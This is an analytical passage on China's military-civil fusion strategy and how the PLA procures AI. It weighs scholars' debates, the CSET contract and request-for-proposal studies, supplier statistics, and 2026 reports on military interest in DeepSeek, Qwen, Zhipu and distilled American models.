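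### Fusion in China and the United States

Kania and Laskai argue that fusion is a response to weakness. If China's leaders had been satisfied with how the defence industry used civilian technology, they would not have needed a national commission to improve it. Xi had largely given up on reforming the big state-owned enterprises, whose monopolies discourage private competitors, and local governments ran inconsistent programmes under the fusion label. Anja Manuel and Kathleen Hicks went further in a Foreign Affairs article that CNAS (2020) excerpted, where they predicted that Beijing's attempt to control innovation would waste time and money and was more likely to delay it than speed it up.

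Kania and Laskai don't go that far. They think China's ability to direct resources over many years may eventually give it a structural advantage, and they already see some success in drones, robotics, launch vehicles and small satellites. But they reject the idea that the advantage already exists. The United States has a long record of turning joint work between government, universities and companies into military technology, including GPS, the integrated circuit and stealth.

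Chinese writers often make the same comparison. They use the term "military-civil fusion" for the American system too, and many think the United States has more of it than any other country. Chinese state media have reported that 85% of the American military's core technology comes from the private sector and that 80% of its suppliers also sell to civilian customers. Weinstein cites a 2019 Chinese analysis that put the share of defence-derived technology reaching civilian use at 15% in China and 50–60% in developed countries.

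These figures deserve some caution because Chinese authors who want reform have a reason to exaggerate American success. The 15% figure also measures only spin-off, so it is poor evidence of whether the PLA can use civilian AI.

In May 2021 Cheung, a specialist in China's defence economy, joined Kania, Laskai, Weinstein and others in an exchange on the website ChinaFile. He wrote that the American arrangements were in many respects far more developed than China's, but that it was too early to say definitively what fusion was or what it contributed. By his account, the Chinese leadership had begun to think seriously about the strategy only around 2016 or 2017. Research on how to measure civil-military integration had stagnated since the 1990s, and Cheung wanted analysts to develop better measures and apply them to several countries.

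Cheung's later work makes the strategy look more ambitious but not much easier to measure. *Back to the Future* (Cheung, 2025) describes "National Strategic Integration" as a policy that is still opaque and in its infancy, but that now seems to guide a wider militarisation of China's politics and economy. As part of this, leaders from the defence industry have moved into the Politburo, provincial posts and ministries. These appointments are evidence that the industry has gained political weight, which could eventually help it direct civilian companies, but they don't show that it already does.

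### Weinstein's reply

Weinstein argued the opposite in a 2021 Foreign Policy article, *Don't Underestimate China's Military-Civil Fusion Efforts*. She accepted that the strategy was incomplete but warned against complacency, because a successful version "could be catastrophic for the United States and its allies". She opened with a Reuters report that BGI, the world's largest genomics company, was collaborating with the Chinese military. She also cited a former senior CIA official, who said of Tencent and similar companies that "if at any point China's security services need assistance, they are providing it".

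BGI is a good example of a prominent civilian company that takes part in fusion. The quotation about Tencent is weaker evidence of fusion, because it comes from one unnamed official and concerns the intelligence services, but it describes the kind of occasional compliance that Kania and Laskai themselves think possible.

In her testimony that March, Weinstein called fusion "far from completion" but said it was more useful to watch for signs of progress than for completion. Her main example was the drone industry. In 2019 a private company, Ziyan, exhibited armed drones that it claimed could use AI to steer, find targets and attack as a swarm. The head of another drone company, Lingkong, credited fusion policy with increasing military demand and said defence companies had approached his firm to cooperate. This evidence is a manufacturer's claims and an executive's opinion, but Kania and Laskai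 also saw progress in that industry.

The two publications agreed more than their titles suggest. Weinstein cited the CNAS brief's point that licence counts miss companies. In the ChinaFile exchange, she criticised the Commerce Department's statement about TikTok because the actual grounds for the ban were data collection and privacy. She also urged officials to invoke fusion only in targeted cases.

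The two sides differed more sharply over what Washington could do. Kania and Laskai wanted it to divide the technology companies from Beijing by offering better access to foreign markets to those that stayed out of military work. Weinstein told the commission that attempts to change incentives inside China had failed and the United States should stop wasting time on them. The disagreement is about how much a Chinese company's choices depend on foreign sales. Commercial incentives can also draw companies closer to the state, as with Qihoo 360, which left the American stock market and then won more security business at home.

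### Whether Kania changed her mind

Kania had qualified her claims about fusion before the 2021 brief, so the record doesn't support reading it as a retraction of her 2017 warning. In 2017, *Battlefield Singularity* already made the PLA's gains conditional on fusion succeeding. In a 2019 article that CNAS (2019) excerpted, she wrote that fusion deserved serious scrutiny and that it was "equally important to recognize the inefficiencies and weaknesses exhibited to date". The 2021 brief was aimed mainly at officials and commentators who had dropped such qualifications.

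Kania's comparison of China with the United States changed after 2017, when she had stressed the Pentagon's trouble in winning over Silicon Valley. By 2021 Amazon and Microsoft were competing for a Pentagon cloud contract, and Google was seeking other defence work after leaving the Pentagon's Project Maven. By then Kania and Laskai judged leading American technology companies "much more open and active" than Chinese ones in pursuing military business. This undercut much of the original case that China had a structural advantage.

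Kania's emphasis shifted again in her 2023 testimony, where she called fusion a "consequential component" of Beijing's strategy, warned of technological surprise and thought the programme's scope and scale were probably on track to exceed those of comparable American efforts. She also called fusion incomplete and aspirational, expected it to fall short of true fusion, and said that officials tend to apply the label to projects that have little to do with it. Three months later she was still correcting American misconceptions on The China Project's podcast *The myths and realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion program* (2023).

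Kania used stronger language in 2023 but repeated the licence counts from 2016 and 2018 and the 2% estimate, without a new count of companies. She added that participation appeared to have grown since, "anecdotally and based on incomplete data/estimates".

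## Who supplies the military's AI: contracts and leading companies since 2023

In September 2025, McFaul and colleagues published a study of 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, which gave much fuller evidence on participation than Kania had in 2023. In these notices, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The team looked closely at the 338 that won two or more, crediting a subsidiary's contracts to its parent, and sorted them into state-owned enterprises (SOEs), research institutions and nontraditional vendors (NTVs), which are companies that do not report state ownership.

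The researchers define "AI-related" broadly, including drones, virtual reality, data labelling and any hardware that might run AI. They searched for hundreds of Chinese terms, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini judge each notice, and settled by hand the cases where the two methods disagreed. Their total can't be compared with the 343 contracts of 2020 to measure growth, because other CSET researchers found those with only 14 search terms. Within the new set, the PLA published 1,039 award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20%, although the researchers report 16%.

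### Count and value

Among the 338 suppliers, NTVs won the most contracts and SOEs won most of the money.

| Type of supplier | Suppliers | Contracts | Share of contracts | Listed value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTVs | 243 | 764 | 48% | $100.8 million | 26% |
| SOEs | 40 | about 411 | 26% | $242.9 million | 63% |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | 26% | $43.4 million | 11% |

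The figure of 411 SOE contracts is an estimate. Dividing the SOEs' $242.9 million total by their average contract value of $747,340 gives 325 contracts with a listed price. Since 21% of the SOEs' contracts had no listed price, the total comes to about 411. The average NTV contract was worth $170,048, less than a quarter of the SOE average.

The team did not classify the 1,222 organisations that won only one contract, and the table leaves them out. Listed prices in the full set total $535.5 million, which leaves about $148 million for these organisations. If all of them were NTVs, the NTVs' share of the money would rise to about 47%, slightly more than the SOEs' share. That is an extreme assumption, but it means the SOEs' lead in value is less secure than the table suggests.

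The number of contracts is a fair guide to how widely the PLA buys, but their value is a better guide to which suppliers it relies on. Research institutes inside the state conglomerates won 121 contracts worth $132.9 million, more than the value of all 243 NTVs' contracts combined. One of them, CETC's Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering, received $5.1 million for a single data system, about 30 times the average NTV contract. Of the 15 organisations with the most contracts, 11 were SOEs or research institutions with defence ties.

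Price is a rough measure of military importance, because a large order may pay mostly for servers and a small one may produce software that many units can copy. The public notices also omit classified purchases. SOEs probably won a larger share of those, since McFaul and colleagues note that they remain shielded from competition for major weapons. But most of the buyers in the data are PLA organisations, so private companies that sell parts or software to a conglomerate mostly don't appear.

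Civilian universities play a larger role than the debate about companies suggests. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts and Tsinghua seven. East China Normal University won five, including one for navigation software for unmanned platforms, yet the Australian Strategic Policy Institute rates it as low risk in its tracker of Chinese universities' defence links. Of the 51 universities with at least two contracts, the institute rates 14 as medium or low risk and omits eight from the tracker.

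### How often bidders win

In the study's data, NTVs won 764 of the 1,254 contracts they bid for, or 61%. Research institutions had the same success rate, and SOEs won 63%. McFaul and colleagues think this challenges the idea that SOEs face little competition, at least for contracts of this kind. They add that their data on losing bids are incomplete because each notice names at most the three most competitive bidders.

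A bigger problem is that the sample contains only the 338 suppliers that won at least twice, while about 2,000 other organisations bid without winning anything. If most of those were small private companies, the success rate for all private bidders would be far below 61%. The data also include sole-source purchases, which can add a win without adding a losing bidder. The comparison suggests that NTVs with a record of winning do about as well as SOEs in tenders where they place near the top, but it is poor evidence of how hard it is for a newcomer to place that high.

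### iFlytek Digital and Sichuan Tengden

iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts, the most of any NTV, including one for an "Intelligent Speech Processing and Translation System" and another for a decision-support system. These contract notices are much stronger evidence that iFlytek companies do speech work for the military than the web page Kania cited in 2017, which is no longer available.

They are weaker evidence that the PLA has found new suppliers without close ties to the state. Despite its NTV label, iFlytek Digital kept its ties to iFlytek's executives after it was sold in 2021. iFlytek itself has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, played a key part in state surveillance in Xinjiang and Tibet, and has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since 2019.

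Sichuan Tengden is the strongest case for the view that fusion has opened the defence market. Founded in 2016, the company won six AI-related contracts in the two years, but its most important sale was the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone, to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues call this one of the first known cases in which a company outside the state sector supplied the PLA with a complete military system. The PLA had previously bought weapons systems only from state-owned enterprises.

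Tengden's founder, though, had been deputy director of the Chengdu aircraft design institute of AVIC, the state aircraft conglomerate, and had helped to design two fighters there. The governments of Fujian and Guangxi later invested heavily in the company. Tengden is therefore an example of a new company winning business once reserved for the conglomerates, but not of the PLA adopting technology developed for civilian customers, which was the main subject of Kania's 2017 argument.

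Chengdu JOUAV, which won 12 contracts, fits that argument better. It makes drones, trades on the Shanghai stock exchange and says it has customers in 40 countries. Most of its PLA contracts were for drones and related equipment, the same kind of product it sells elsewhere.

### What the PLA asks for

The PLA's own requests help explain why most contracts are small. *China's Military AI Wish List*, published by CSET in February 2026, examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and CSET's researchers found none for a major weapons system. They think the PLA was trying out prototypes and had low expectations of any single one. They also think it described sensitive projects so openly to reach companies that had never worked for it.

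Many of the requests were for software to help commanders make decisions, which the PLA sees partly as a remedy for weaknesses in its officer corps. One buyer wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted to detect submarines in sonar data, track satellites, or build a library for faking video and audio from source material in at least ten languages. The researchers chose not to count requests by task, so the study can't show whether command software's share of the PLA's buying has risen from 4% in 2020.

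This is good evidence of demand for commercial AI, but not of what the PLA received. CSET did not establish whether any request led to a working system that the PLA adopted. Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests would not give a success rate, because neither study matches each request with its award. The quotations are also hard for outsiders to check, because the requests are no longer online and the researchers withheld references to individual documents.

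### Two per cent of companies, most of the suppliers

Nontraditional vendors (NTVs) make up 72% of the 338 suppliers. This is compatible with the 2019 estimate that only 2% of China's private high-tech enterprises did defence work, because the first figure is a share of suppliers and the second is a share of all private high-tech enterprises.

If a country had 100,000 private high-tech enterprises and 2% of them did defence work, it would have 2,000 private suppliers. If another 500 state companies, institutes and universities also supplied the military, 80% of all suppliers would be private, even though 98% of the private enterprises did no defence work.

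The Chinese figures fit this pattern. The 243 NTVs would be 2% of about 12,000 companies, and an economy of China's size has far more high-tech enterprises than that. Even if all 1,560 winners were private, they would be 2% of 78,000. The comparison is rough because the 2% estimate covers all defence work and is several years older, and because some NTVs may have hidden state owners.

Critics of the strong view are right that most Chinese technology companies probably don't work for the PLA. But that does little to limit the PLA's supply of AI, because an army doesn't need thousands of AI companies, and these contracts drew 3,789 bidders, more than the PLA could use.

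### Fusion policy or an AI boom

Fedasiuk and colleagues wrote in 2021 that fusion was speeding up the PLA's adoption of AI. McFaul and colleagues are more cautious, saying it is unclear whether fusion policy is responsible for the trends in their data, and that the data do little to explain why so many of the suppliers are young. In their conclusion, though, they say the government's efforts to widen the supplier base "may be yielding results".

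About ten of the 338 suppliers were founded each year from 2000 to 2012. Then 73 nontraditional vendors (NTVs), 30% of all NTVs, were founded between 2015 and 2017. In those years Xi made fusion a national strategy and the Party set up its fusion commission, but Chinese technology companies and commercial AI were also growing rapidly. The increase could have come from the policy, the commercial growth, or both.

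A company's founding date is also a poor guide to when it turned to military work. Many of the older NTVs now advertise AI products they can't have offered when they started. Companies founded after 2020 have had less time to obtain qualifications and win two contracts, so the sample would contain fewer of them even if new companies were entering the market faster than ever.

A better test would follow similar companies over time and see whether those in provinces that carried out fusion reforms early were more likely to start bidding. No such study has settled the matter. A comparison with 2020 can't replace one, because the figures measure different things. Private companies made up 61% of suppliers in 2020 and NTVs make up 72% now, but the 2020 figure covers every identified winner, including those that sold to state companies, and uses a stricter definition of "private". CSET's 2026 study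 says that earlier research found the PLA's AI supplier base "has indeed diversified", but these two figures aren't enough to prove it.

The suppliers' locations suggest that military supply is somewhat separate from the best-known commercial AI. Beijing has 97 suppliers, but Zhejiang province has only five, even though Alibaba and DeepSeek are both based in its capital, Hangzhou.

### The leading AI companies

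The procurement studies mostly cover companies little known outside China. Since June 2026, American officials and journalists have made more specific claims about the companies behind China's leading models.

That month the Pentagon's updated Section 1260H list included Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, according to CNA's *Why Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on Pentagon’s list* (2026). A company qualifies as a "Chinese military company" if the PLA owns or controls it, or if the Pentagon identifies it as a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry. Under the statute, that category includes companies with research partnerships with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and companies in a fusion enterprise zone.

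A company can therefore meet the test without selling anything to the PLA. A listing shows the Pentagon's judgement about a company but does not by itself establish participation or direction. The analysts in CNA's article similarly treat the list as a sign of how Washington views the relationship between Chinese business and the military.

Military purchasing records offer more direct evidence. Two House committees cited several of them in a House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which their Republican chairmen released on 20 November. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes these requests:

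- In October 2024 a military buyer wanted the GLM models of Zhipu, a Beijing developer, to run on an office network.
- In January 2026 another buyer asked for servers for a command system, on which developers could work with both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.
- In May 2026 a project to develop software and AI agents named DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and models from MiniMax. All had to work without internet access.
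- In July 2026 one buyer wanted DeepSeek or Qwen to help with medical records and clinical decisions, and another specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a training network, where it was to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

These requests show that PLA buyers considered the leading commercial models useful. They are also evidence that the buyers had access to the models, or at least assumed they would. The committees identified no case of the PLA using DeepSeek in a live operation.

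The requests don't show that DeepSeek or Alibaba took part. Both release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, so the company that won the January order might only have to supply servers. In the same investigation, Airbnb told the committees that it ran customised Qwen models for customer support on computers in the United States, and that it had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed a commercial agreement with one. The PLA can also run Qwen without Alibaba's help. A contractor might still hire the developer to adapt a model, but showing that would require separate evidence.

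In the report's foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee write that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". But a military request for a model that is already public is not evidence that Beijing directs its developer.

The clearest evidence that the Chinese military can use companies' AI without their cooperation concerns American companies. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story from the end of July, draws on a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analysed over 60 of the papers. The documents describe wide use of distillation, in which engineers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

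Researchers from PLA Unit 96941, which works on military intelligence and cyber warfare, wanted help with sensitive source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close ties to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system that monitors social media. Anthropic told Reuters that it does not offer commercial access to Claude in China.

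Some examples in the story do not involve an American model. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, for instance, used distillation, a standard engineering step, to shrink an image-processing model until it fitted on a drone. In the examples that do involve American models, military-linked researchers gained from companies in a rival country that were not trying to help them. Nobody would call OpenAI a participant in military-civil fusion on this evidence, and the same standard should apply to DeepSeek when the only evidence is that the PLA wants its model.

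The committees' findings about Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, are harder to explain by access alone. The committees reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force, whose work is thought to include signals intelligence and cyber espionage, had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. According to CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, Zhipu had released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download on 16 June, so visitors who only wanted to run that model did not need to go to the company's offices.

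The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but according to IANS they did not say what the visitors discussed. The bureau could have been paying Zhipu to adapt a model, which would be participation, or telling it what to develop next, which would be direction. The visits are also consistent with the bureau having asked for help and not received it.
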